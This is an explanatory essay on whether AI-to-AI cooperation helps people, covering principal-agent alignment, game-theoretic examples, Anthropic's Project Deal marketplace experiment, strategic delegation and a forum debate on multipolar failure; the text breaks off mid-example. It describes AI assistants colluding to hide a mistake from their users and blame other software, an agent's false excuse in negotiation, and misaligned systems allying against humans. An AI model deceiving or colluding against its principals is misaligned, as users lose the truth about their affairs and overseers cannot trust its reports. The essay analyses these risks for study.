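# How principal alignment determines whether AI-to-AI cooperation helps humans

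## The argument and the terms it uses

AI agents are software systems that choose and carry out actions for a person or an organisation. They answer email, book travel, write code, and buy and sell. As more people use them, agents increasingly have to deal with agents that work for somebody else. A recurring argument in AI safety is that cooperation between agents helps people if each agent faithfully serves the person it works for, but harms them if the agents use the same skill at cooperating to pursue goals that people do not share.

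Ana and Ben want to meet, and each has an AI assistant to arrange it. The assistants compare calendars and constraints and settle on Thursday at ten, which suits both users better than the time the assistants would have found by guessing separately. A week later the assistants discover that they entered the appointment in the wrong time zone, and that Ana and Ben each missed a client call because of it. The assistants agree to blame the calendar software instead of telling their users the truth, and both keep to the story. In both episodes the assistants exchanged information, reached an agreement and relied on each other to keep it, but the second agreement harmed Ana and Ben.

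### Principals, agents and alignment

Economists call the party that delegates work the principal and the party that does it the agent, as *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) explains. In the example, Ana and Ben are the principals and the assistants are the agents. Economists' standard worry is moral hazard, where the agent puts less effort into the principal's project than it would into its own. AI systems raise a version of this problem, partly because people struggle to convey everything they want. A system that does its best to achieve the goal it was given can still produce a result its user would have refused.

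Alignment is the degree to which an agent's preferences over outcomes match its principal's. "Preferences" here means a ranking of outcomes that the agent's choices follow, and implies nothing about feelings or desires. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures alignment on a scale from 0, where the agent's preferences are the exact opposite of the principal's, to 1, where the two are identical. A faithful agent ranks outcomes as its principal does and acts on that ranking. A partly aligned agent gives weight to its principal's interests and to something else, such as its own performance rating.

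*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed cooperative AI as a research field, separates two problems that the example combines. Getting Ana's assistant to do what Ana wants is a "vertical" coordination problem, because there is one clear principal, whose wishes take priority over the machine's. Finding a time that suits both Ana and Ben is a "horizontal" problem, because there are two principals and both their preferences should count. Dafoe and colleagues expect the practical work of horizontal coordination to shift from people to their machines as AI improves, as it does when the assistants arrange a meeting that Ana and Ben would once have arranged by telephone.

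That shift makes the vertical relation so important to the horizontal one. When Ana and Ben bargain in person, the bargain clearly reflects their own preferences. When their assistants bargain for them, the result is an agreement between Ana and Ben only to the extent that each assistant stands in the right vertical relation to its user. Dafoe and colleagues leave most of the vertical problem to alignment researchers, and say that cooperative AI takes agents' fundamental preferences as given. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means a method for improving cooperation will, on its own terms, count as a success whether or not the cooperating agents want what people want.

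### Cooperation, cooperative skill and collusion

Cooperation is joint action that leaves the participants better off, by their own preferences, than if they had acted separately. Dafoe and colleagues add that a worse outcome must have been possible for them, since otherwise they had no opportunity to cooperate or to fail to. The definition doesn't cover effects on people outside the group, so by this definition the two assistants cooperated when they hid their mistake.

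Cooperative skill is the ability to reach and keep such joint action, whatever the agents use it for. Dafoe and colleagues divide it into understanding what others believe, want and will do; communicating with them, including where there is reason for mistrust; and making commitments others can rely on. They also include institutions, the norms and rules that support these abilities, though institutions belong to the setting as much as to any one agent.

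Some definitions of cooperative intelligence require a good result. The forum post *Cooperative AI*, by a staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, favours defining it as an ability to achieve one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". By that definition, the assistants' cover-up showed no cooperative intelligence, and more cooperative intelligence could hardly be bad. But the definition doesn't remove the difficulty, because nobody knows how to train the socially useful part alone. The same post grants that an agent also needs the underlying abilities for deception, manipulation and extortion, a problem that a neutral definition keeps in view.

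Propensity is how readily an agent uses an ability. The post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* recommends studying it separately from capability. For example, two assistants may be able to coordinate a cover story but never do so.

Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group or that the principals do not want, though usage varies. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) applies the word to agents that coordinate for their own benefit at the expense of others in their group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, while noting that the ordinary sense also involves secrecy, a requirement that remains in dispute. It includes agents whose interests fit together from the start but that are "jointly misaligned", so collusion need not begin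 between rivals. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, says that no clear-cut technical line separates cooperation from collusion. An observer who saw only how the assistants exchanged messages and kept their promises could not tell which of their two agreements was collusion without also knowing what Ana and Ben wanted.

### The same game with two different results

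In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Suppose each assistant, when looking for a meeting time, can either be open about its user's free hours or be guarded and claim that only the user's favourite hour is free. The payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this kind, fit this case. The first number in each cell is the payoff to Ana's assistant and the second is the payoff to Ben's.

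| | Ben's assistant is open | Ben's assistant is guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant is open** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Ana's assistant is guarded** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If both AIs are open, they find a good meeting time. If only one is guarded, its user gets their preferred hour and the other user has to rearrange their day. If both are guarded, they don't arrange a meeting.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both assistants to be guarded, because either would then drop from 0 to −0.5 by becoming open alone. If both are open, either can raise its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by becoming guarded, and if only one is open, it can raise its payoff from −0.5 to 0 the same way. The equilibrium therefore gives each assistant 0, although each would get 1 if both were open.

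Cooperative skill raises the players' payoffs from 0 to 1. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one player can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma with a conditional commitment, binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. If Ana's assistant makes this commitment, Ben's assistant can no longer get 1.5 by defecting. It gets 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates. If the assistants are faithful, Ana and Ben receive the same payoffs as their assistants, and the commitment makes both users better off.

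The same table can describe the missed calls if each assistant cares more about its rating than about keeping its user informed. "Open" becomes "stays silent" and "guarded" becomes "reports the mistake". If both stay silent, they protect their ratings and each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 1.5 because it receives credit for honesty, and the silent one gets −0.5 because it takes the blame. If both report, each gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to report, so Ana and Ben learn what happened. If the assistants can make conditional commitments, they both stay silent instead. Their payoffs again rise from 0 to 1, but their users are now worse off. The strategic problem and its solution are the same as before, but the payoffs no longer measure what Ana and Ben get.

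### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Cooperative skill helps agents get what they jointly prefer. (A definition, if it concerns what agents are able to do; an empirical claim, if it concerns what they will do.)
2. Faithful agents prefer what their principals prefer. (A definition.)
3. Misaligned agents prefer something else. (A definition. It is an empirical claim that they would jointly prefer something that harms people.)
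4. So the effect of cooperative skill on people depends on the alignment of the agents that have it. (The conclusion.)

Premise 1 is close to trivial if cooperative skill means the ability to reach jointly preferred outcomes. It is no longer trivial if someone proposes to train a particular ability, such as reasoning about other agents' beliefs, and expects this to increase cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues give a counterexample in which this ability, which usually supports cooperation, can undermine it. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. If each knows the number of rounds, knows that the other knows it, and so on for as many levels as there are rounds, then each expects betrayal in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and eventually in every round, so neither cooperates. Players who reason less deeply about each other can keep cooperating.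 Some experiments with human participants point in the same direction, since people may contribute more to a common pool when they have to decide quickly.

Premise 2 rests on a simple deduction. Cooperation leaves each agent better off by its own ranking, and a faithful agent ranks outcomes as its principal does, so cooperation between faithful agents leaves each principal better off too. The deduction is sound, but whether any existing system is faithful has to be settled by observation.

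Premise 3 supports less than it may seem to, because a misaligned agent's preferences differ from its principal's somewhere but not necessarily everywhere. Assistants that care only about ratings would still agree on Thursday at ten, because satisfied users give good ratings. Two misaligned agents may also have no reason to conspire. If Ana's assistant cares about its rating and Ben's cares only about finishing quickly, a cover-up may be worth the trouble to only one of them. Misaligned agents' cooperation can harm people only if the agents jointly prefer some outcome that leaves people worse off. The clearest case is an unassigned shared goal, meaning a goal that several agents pursue and that no principal gave them. Agents with different goals might also make a bargain that gives each part of what it wants.

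The conclusion is therefore only that cooperative skill alone does not determine whether cooperation helps humans. This is weaker than the claim that aligned cooperation is good and misaligned cooperation is bad. Sourbut and colleagues support the weaker claim with a formal model of delegation in which alignment and capability can occur in any combination, so even a high level of cooperative skill does not indicate whose preferences it serves.

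Dafoe and colleagues offer a more general hope, that large and widely distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to make people better off on balance. They call this the hypothesis that broad cooperative competence is beneficial. Their main reason is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that the gains will often outweigh. This is a good reason when the cooperators are people, or agents faithful to people. When the cooperators are misaligned agents, the guaranteed benefit goes to the agents, and people are the outsiders who may be harmed.

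In this report, cooperation "helps people" when it raises principals' welfare, meaning the average payoff of the principals. Sourbut and colleagues use this average to judge what they call a delegation game, in which the agents make the moves and the results count by what the principals receive. A payoff measures how well an outcome fits a principal's preferences. Hammond and colleagues similarly use "welfare" to mean how far a group achieves its objectives, and they make no claim about wellbeing. The average can rise even when one principal loses, so it is a looser standard than requiring everyone to gain. It also leaves out people with no agent in the game, who can still be harmed. German motorists seem to have been harmed in this way when petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms. In the investigation that Hammond and colleagues describe, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

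### Three views and two disputed questions

People who accept these premises still disagree about what to work on. One view is that alignment is nearly all that matters, because cooperation between faithful agents is cooperation between the people they serve, and capable faithful agents will work out the details. Another is that cooperation needs work of its own, because faithful agents can still leave everyone badly off, as the two guarded assistants did. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) takes this second view and asks which arrangements can last when people and AI systems all adapt to one another. A third view stresses the danger of making AI systems better at cooperating before anyone has secured alignment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course also warns that a misaligned system with strong abilities to influence others would be much more dangerous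 than one without them. The size of the danger depends largely on two disputed questions. The first is whether misaligned systems would have enough in common to act together. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that even systems misaligned with each other could find an alliance against people worthwhile. The second is whether cooperation that agents learn in approved work carries over to work that nobody approved. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* expects that it will, because the wanted and unwanted kinds of situation are so alike in structure that training can hardly teach agents to cooperate in one kind without the other.

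## The case that cooperation between faithful agents is cooperation between people

The view that alignment is nearly all that matters depends on the deduction that when faithful agents gain from a deal, their principals gain too. If the deduction holds, agents that are better at finding such deals make people better off, and nobody needs to teach the agents to value cooperation for its own sake.

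### Why the agents' gains are the principals' gains

Suppose Ana's assistant and Ben's assistant are considering a deal, and that Ana and Ben will carry on as before if the assistants do not agree. If Ana's assistant prefers the deal to no deal, Ana does too, because a faithful assistant ranks the two outcomes in the same order as she does. The same is true of Ben and his assistant. This reasoning holds for any number of faithful agents and any kind of deal, so if all the agents prefer a deal to no deal, all their principals do too.

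This also holds when the result of a deal is uncertain. Sourbut and colleagues treat two sets of payoffs as expressing the same preferences if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Write *u* for an agent's expected payoff and *v* for its principal's. If the agent is faithful, *v* = *a* × *u* + *c*, where *a* is positive, and so

*v*(deal) − *v*(no deal) = *a* × [*u*(deal) − *u*(no deal)].

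If the agent gains, the right-hand side is positive, so the principal gains too. When every principal gains, their welfare, measured by their average payoff, rises.

Conversely, if all the principals would prefer some deal, their faithful agents all prefer it too and will never reject it because of their own tastes.

"No deal" has to mean what would have happened if the agents had never met. If Ben's assistant threatens to flood Ana's inbox unless she pays, Ana may prefer paying to the flood, but she would have been better off without the encounter. The proof also compares each deal only with no deal. It doesn't show that the agents will find the best deal, or any deal.

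Defenders of this view expect capable agents to learn to cooperate easily. Sourbut and colleagues require their measures of capability and alignment to satisfy a similar condition: maximally capable agents reach the highest welfare available to them, and if each agent is also fully aligned, the principals reach theirs, provided that the agents' payoffs correctly weigh one principal's gains against another's. But "maximally capable" here includes capability as a group, so the condition assumes the skill at cooperating that defenders expect to come easily.

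### Deals that people would not have made themselves

AI agents could save people some time on the deals they already make, but the larger promise is that agents will make deals that people never get round to. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the effort of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and making sure both sides keep to them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. In a talk of the same title, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explain that many transaction costs are labour costs, and AI makes this labour cheaper.

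For example, Ben owns a lamp that is worth $8 to him and $14 to Ana. A sale at any price in between would produce a total gain of $6. But if finding each other, exchanging messages and haggling would take $5 worth of each person's time, the sale isn't worthwhile and Ben keeps the lamp. If their assistants can do the same work for 50 cents each, the sale goes ahead. Both people prefer it to no deal, and together they end up $5 better off.

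Shahidi and colleagues also expect new kinds of market to become possible as it gets cheaper to find out what people want, verify who they are and enforce contracts. They write that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question, because agents can also cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. Congestion is easy to imagine when an enquiry takes almost no effort to send. Horton and colleagues add a smaller objection from an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes. Some people enjoy the errand, and for them the transaction cost is part of what they are buying.

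### Project Deal

The most direct evidence that agents can make such deals comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude models traded employees' belongings in a marketplace. It ran for a week in December 2025 with 69 employees from the company's San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold.

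Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals on the company's Slack. They negotiated in ordinary language, without a fixed protocol. Participants could not intervene, and the agents did not ask them to approve deals.

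Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning people would exchange the goods, and participants learned which one only after completing a survey about all four.

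In the real market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. One agent offered a free day with its user's dog, another employee's agent accepted, and the employees followed through. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings stayed close to 4, the midpoint. Of the participants, 46% told Anthropic they would pay for such a service.

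These results show that agents can find trading partners and reach agreements that people will honour, after only a short interview. They are weaker evidence that the participants gained more than they would have without agents. Agents ran all four markets, so Anthropic could not compare them with employees trading for themselves. Some of the 186 deals might have happened anyway if someone had put up a noticeboard and given everybody $100 to spend. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents and calls the project a pilot with a self-selected group. They were trading with colleagues in a market that Anthropic did not try to make especially competitive. An agent buying from a company that tries to exploit its weaknesses would face a harder test.

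### When one agent is stronger than the other

In the two mixed markets, Anthropic could measure how much people lose when a weaker agent represents them. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price across the four markets was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the buyer's saving was about 12% of the mean price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

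Anthropic's price estimates come from 782 completed sales and adjust for differences between items. But those sales did not happen at random, and the company warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities. Items that Opus offered were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, though this difference falls just short of statistical significance.

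Other experiments found effects in the same direction, though their size varies. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of negotiations between AI agents in consumer markets, found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers did when both sides had strong agents.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. On average, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but not significantly so in statistical terms. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus market and 11 those of their Haiku market. With so few people, this split could easily be chance, so it's still possible that some of them did notice. Still, if people can't tell that their agent is getting them worse prices, they have no reason to replace it, and competition between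 providers will do little to protect them.

This is all consistent with the proof. A buyer who pays $2.45 too much may still prefer the purchase to not buying. The extra money goes to the seller, so their average payoff in dollars stays the same. Unequal agents can therefore make some people steadily richer at the expense of others while every deal benefits both sides and principals' welfare rises. Someone who cares about how the gains are divided will want agents of similar strength, but both sides can gain even when the agents are unequal.

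Mutual gain requires that each agent can recognise a bad deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI agents bargaining over supply contracts, measured how often agents accepted contracts that lost them money. In the least capable of three tiers of models, the rate was 22.4% when delay was equally costly to both sides and 16.5% when delay cost nothing. The rates were 0.6% and 0% in the middle tier, and 0% in both conditions in the most capable tier. An agent that accepts a loss by mistake may have exactly its principal's preferences, but it fails to act on them, so the proof no longer protects its principal. These figures partly support the view, since the losses almost disappeared in the better models, but they also mean that people with the cheapest agents may miss out on the guarantee.

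*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could come to dominate others through their agents. It describes two remedies that supporters of AI agents have proposed. One is a baseline service that gives everyone an adequate agent. The other is a credential system that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar capability. Credentials would protect people with weak agents from bad prices but leave them with fewer trading partners, which undercuts the reason for having an agent. The paper also points out that people already have much less power than the online platforms they deal with, and that agents could reduce this imbalance. An agent that loses a few dollars to a better agent might still get its user a better result than the user would get alone against a large company.

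### When the agent does not know what its principal wants

One participant in Project Deal found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how accurately Claude had guessed his taste from so little information. But an agent can know someone's taste and still get their preferences wrong. He may well have liked this model more than any other and still not wanted a second one.

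The proof requires an agent and its principal to agree on whether this deal is better than no deal, even if they agree on nearly everything else. If the buyer's agent thinks the purchase is better than no purchase and the buyer thinks it is worse, the agent will accept a deal the buyer would have refused, even though it was trying to serve him. The seller still gains, because the seller's agent made no mistake. Such a misunderstanding removes the guarantee only for the principal whose agent misunderstood.

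Agents could remedy this by asking more questions, either in a longer interview or before each purchase, but this would take up some of the time they were supposed to save. In the lamp example, Ana gains only if her assistant can do the work for much less than $5 of her time, and a few rounds of questions could use up the difference. Agents could ask fewer questions by checking only about expensive or unusual purchases, or by consulting records that would show a snowboard already in the cupboard. Either way, the number of worthwhile deals depends on how efficiently an agent can learn what its principal wants, as well as how efficiently it can negotiate.

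Some preferences may not exist until the principal has looked at what is available. Horton and colleagues count forming preferences as one of the tasks a consumer must do to use a market. If the agent looks instead, the principal may never form the preference the agent is supposed to follow. The agent then has to predict what its principal would have wanted, and no one can easily check the prediction.

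An agent can also be wrong about the other side's offer. In the negotiation over the dog, one employee's agent explained a delay by falsely saying that it had been busy moving into a new home. This did no harm, but a false claim about a bicycle's condition could lead a buyer's faithful agent to accept a deal that its principal would refuse if he knew the truth. The proof concerns the deal that the principals actually get, so the agents need accurate information about the deal as well as about the people they serve.

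### When principals do not want faithful agents

So far, the principals have wanted agents that share their preferences, and the difficulty has been supplying them. But economists have known since the 1980s that a principal can sometimes do better with an agent whose preferences differ from its own, which is called strategic delegation. The standard example is a market with two firms, each with an owner who wants profit and a manager who decides how much to produce. In 1985, John Vickers analysed a contract that rewards the manager for output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, reached a similar result for contracts that reward sales revenue.

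Suppose that two firms make the same product at no cost, and that the price is 12 minus their total output. Each firm's profit is the price multiplied by its own output. If the rival produces *q*, a manager maximises profit by producing (12 − *q*)/2. Both managers are therefore maximising profit when each produces 4. The price is then 12 − 8 = 4, and each owner earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Now the first owner changes her manager's contract, so that he tries to maximise profit plus 3 for every unit he produces. She can lower his fixed salary to compensate, so the new contract need not cost her more. The manager now treats each unit as if it sold for 3 more, and his best choice becomes (15 − *q*)/2. The rival manager still maximises profit. He knows about the contract and expects the first manager to produce more, so he produces less. The outputs settle at 6 for the first firm and 3 for the second, and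 the price falls to 3. The first owner earns 18 and the second earns 9.

The second owner can do the same. If both reward output, each owner's best bonus is 2.4 per unit. Each firm then produces 4.8, the price falls to 2.4, and each owner earns 2.4 × 4.8 = 11.52. The table gives the profits of the first and second owner in each case, which follow from the formulas for Vickers's contract in Fanti, Gori and Sodini's *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*.

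| | **Second owner rewards only profit** | **Second owner also rewards output** |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner rewards only profit** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **First owner also rewards output** | 18, 9 | 11.52, 11.52 |

If the second owner does not reward output, the first owner earns 18 by rewarding it and 16 otherwise. If the second owner does, the first earns 11.52 by rewarding it and 9 otherwise. The same is true for the second owner, so the only equilibrium is for both to reward output, although both would earn more if neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one between the open and guarded assistants, but here the players are the principals, and defecting means choosing an agent that is not faithful.

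The bonus works only if the rival manager knows about it. If he did not, he would go on producing 4. The first manager would then produce 5.5, the price would be 2.5, and his owner would earn 13.75, less than the 16 she would have earned with a faithful manager. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that managers know each other's contracts, and they note that each owner would want hers to be widely known. They expect managers who compete repeatedly to learn each other's incentives anyway. An owner can get the same effect without a bonus by hiring a manager known to be aggressive. A person choosing an AI agent could do something similar by picking a model widely known as a stubborn negotiator.

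Fershtman and Judd grant that the owners could also reach an equilibrium by ordering their managers to produce 4 units each, if they knew in advance how much customers would buy. In practice, owners hire managers partly because they do not know this and want someone who can respond to conditions as they arise. People have much the same reason to give an AI agent room to decide for itself.

The proof still holds for any group of faithful agents, but strategic delegation gives principals a reason not to choose faithful agents. Better alignment techniques would not remove this reason. If these techniques let people give an agent exactly the goals they choose, they would also make it easier to give the agent goals that its principal does not share. Sourbut and colleagues leave this problem aside because they do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents.

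How much this matters depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd find that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows very large, and a monopolist has no rival to influence. If two firms compete on price with somewhat different products, owners want managers who are less eager to sell than a profit-maximiser. Each manager's higher price encourages the other to raise his, and both owners earn more than they would with faithful managers, at their customers' expense. Fanti and colleagues show that the original dilemma also weakens if managers have enough power to negotiate their own bonuses. When the products are identical and managers have more than a third of the bargaining power, rewarding only profit becomes an equilibrium as well. AI agents do not normally negotiate their own pay, so the original model, in which the owner alone sets the contract, seems to fit them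 better.

Project Deal offers a little evidence on whether people gain by giving their agents a more aggressive attitude than their own. Some participants asked for friendly negotiation, while others told their agents to bargain hard and start with low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for those prices, the difference was around $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. But participants gave these instructions privately, so the instructions couldn't influence a rival the way a publicly known contract can. If people could publish their agents' instructions, a promise never to pay more than $40 for the bicycle might be worth making, even for someone willing to pay $60.

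## The case that faithful agents also need skill at cooperating

The case for teaching faithful agents to cooperate is that they can otherwise leave all their principals badly off, and that being faithful does not make an agent able to prevent this. The opposing view is that people with faithful agents could ask those agents to work out how to cooperate. If that would succeed, research on cooperation can wait, because solving alignment will solve cooperation too.

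### Whether aligned agents could design their own cooperation

The two sides argued the point in the comments on Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a forum post about how a world with many AI systems might destroy itself. Critch, an AI researcher, blames processes that would run much the same way whichever agents carried out each part. In one of his stories, two countries build AI systems that detect attacks and automatically retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In another story, automated organisations trade and expand until they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would make the war less likely, but he also considers the practice of answering threats with threats an essential cause.

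Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the systems in these stories were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not pursue their own users' goals. She argued that once each system is aligned with its user, people can have the first, uncooperative systems design cooperative ones. The systems would also have a reason to change themselves, since an agent that sees even a small chance of meeting cooperative agents can gain by becoming able to cooperate with them. Kosoy thought it plausible that cooperation reduces to alignment, but she wanted more research and granted that systems aligned with different users might interact wastefully.

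Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why an aligned AI chief executive that saw such a disaster coming would not explain this to its board. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to stop asking. In his scenario, regular consultations keep the executive close to the board's wishes but slow the company down. Each board cuts them to keep up with its rivals, while wishing the others would stop cutting theirs. The executive may warn its board about the consequences, but Critch thinks the companies lack an agreement with one another. Christiano answered that an executive that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. He agreed, though, that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

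Part of this disagreement is about what counts as aligned. If the board knew everything its executive knew and would still choose speed, given what its rivals were doing, then the executive is faithful when it hurries, and the boards are in a Prisoner's Dilemma that better alignment would not change. If the board would have chosen differently if it had understood the consequences, then the executive has failed it, and Christiano's diagnosis is right. Critch's story seems to contain both kinds of case.

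Carl Shulman sided with Kosoy and Christiano. He argued that honest and capable AI advisers would warn leaders that they were heading for catastrophe, and that the few countries able to force a slowdown would have strong reasons to agree on one. He thought aligned systems could do the technical work on cooperation once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI.

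Another commenter replied with a version of the war story in which the military systems are mostly aligned and very good at many things, but bad at bargaining with an adversary. Leaders trust them because of their other successes. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, each side misjudges how far the other will go, and the war happens anyway. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand such complete control to systems that couldn't forecast the risk.

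Both sides can accept that a sufficiently capable agent could design good ways to cooperate. They differ on whether people will rely on agents before the agents are that capable. If people do, a war could break out before the agents can design a way to prevent it. Critch also had a more practical reason for recommending work on cooperation, which was that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano thought those incentives might produce systems that merely appear to do a good job. This second dispute is about where an extra researcher would do most good, and settling it would not settle whether faithful agents would cooperate.

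### A game that almost aligned agents lose

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example of how much can go wrong. Two agents provide a service together. Each chooses the quality of its own part, from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the worse part. People care only about the quality of the service. Each agent cares about it too, but also gets a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one. If the parts are equally good, the agents split the bonus equally.

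If both agents choose 7, people get a service of quality 7 and each agent gets 7 + 2 = 9. But either agent could raise its payoff to 10 by choosing 6, which would lower the quality to 6 and give that agent the full bonus. The table shows what happens if the agents then take turns making their best reply to each other.

| First agent's choice | Second agent's choice | Agents' payoffs | Quality people get |
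|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 9, 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 10, 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5, 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3, 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 4, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 |

The last row is the only equilibrium. If both agents choose the same quality above 0, either gains 1 by going one step lower. If their choices differ, the agent with the higher quality gains by lowering it. The agents end up with 2 each instead of the 9 each they could have had, and people get the worst service possible. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that common learning algorithms would reach this equilibrium if each optimizes only its own agent's payoff.

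The result does not depend on the short quality scale. They describe the agents as almost perfectly aligned with people, which may seem generous when the bonus is 4 and quality only goes up to 7. But if quality ran from 0 to 1,000 and the bonus stayed the same, no agent's payoff would differ from the quality of the service by more than 0.4% of the scale. An agent would still gain 1 point by going one step lower, so the agents would still end up at 0.

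The same numbers can also describe two faithful agents, each sharing the preferences of a different group of people, when the two groups disagree slightly. For instance, Ana and Ben might each have an assistant write half of a joint report that is only as good as its worse half. Both want a good report, but each would slightly prefer to pay for less assistant time than the other. If their payoffs match the table, perfectly faithful assistants will produce a worthless report.

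This is consistent with the proof that faithful agents' gains are their principals' gains. The assistants and their users would all gain from an agreement to choose 7, but the assistants either never reach one or cannot trust each other to keep it.

### Ways for faithful agents to reach a better result

Another of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples helps show what cooperative skill would have to include. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units and places no value on cleaning the other's. If both funds clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000, because each also values what the other gives. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to climate charities gets 50,000 and leaves the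 other with 20,000. The only equilibrium is for both to clean streets, even if AI managers carry out the funds' wishes perfectly.

If the funds faced this choice every year, each could give to climate charities until the other failed to, and from then on give only to street cleaning. With these payoffs, that threat is enough to keep both giving to climate charities as long as the chance of another round is always at least 50%. Repetition doesn't help with one-time decisions, such as whether to start a nuclear war. Cooperation that relies on repetition can also collapse. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe earlier work by Moon and Conitzer on players in a social network, where a gradual change in conditions could cause a sudden shift from everyone cooperating to no one cooperating.

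AI agents can also read each other's code. Suppose each fund publishes the program that will decide how to spend its money. A program could give to climate charities if the other fund's program is an exact copy of itself, and clean streets otherwise. If both funds use this program, both give, and neither gains by switching to a different one. This fits Kosoy's argument, because a fund that would otherwise always clean its streets loses nothing by adopting the program if the other fund always cleans its own, and gains 10,000 units if the other has adopted it too.

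But the programs have to be identical, and two funds with different causes would probably need different code. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program. It cooperates 1% of the time without looking at its opponent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does whatever the opponent would do. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until the 1% chance ends the chain and both cooperate. A fund that always cleaned its streets against this program would get 50,000 units 1% of the time and 30,000 the rest, or 30,200 on average, so it does better by cooperating.

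These programs show that faithful agents can sometimes escape a bad equilibrium without changing what they want. But the programs require more than faithful agents, because each fund has to let the other read its code and be sure that the published program is the one running. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this approach leaves open how an agent would learn or work out that it should use such a program. An agent could know the best program and still gain nothing from it if its principal won't publish the code, or if the other fund's agent has never heard of the idea.

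For high-stakes decisions that come only once, agents could instead give up their most damaging options beforehand in small steps, each checking that the other has taken its step before continuing. Countries reduce their nuclear arsenals in a similar way. This approach does not always work, and finding out whether it can is computationally hard in general.

The ability to make commitments can also create conflicts. In slides by Conitzer, one self-driving car hints that it will tailgate another until that car's passenger takes the wheel and pulls over. The second car accuses it of bluffing. Both cars could be serving their passengers faithfully, but if neither backs down, both passengers may end up in a crash. Agents therefore need to avoid commitments that clash, as well as be good at making them.

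### Delegation games and the four measures

These examples show that faithful agents can fail, but they do not show how much faithfulness and cooperation each contribute to a good result. Sourbut and colleagues try to separate the two using delegation games, in which each principal has one agent and every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals.

Their main example has two self-driving cars that can take either the autobahn or a road along the beach. Each car gets a payoff of 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beach road. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beach road.

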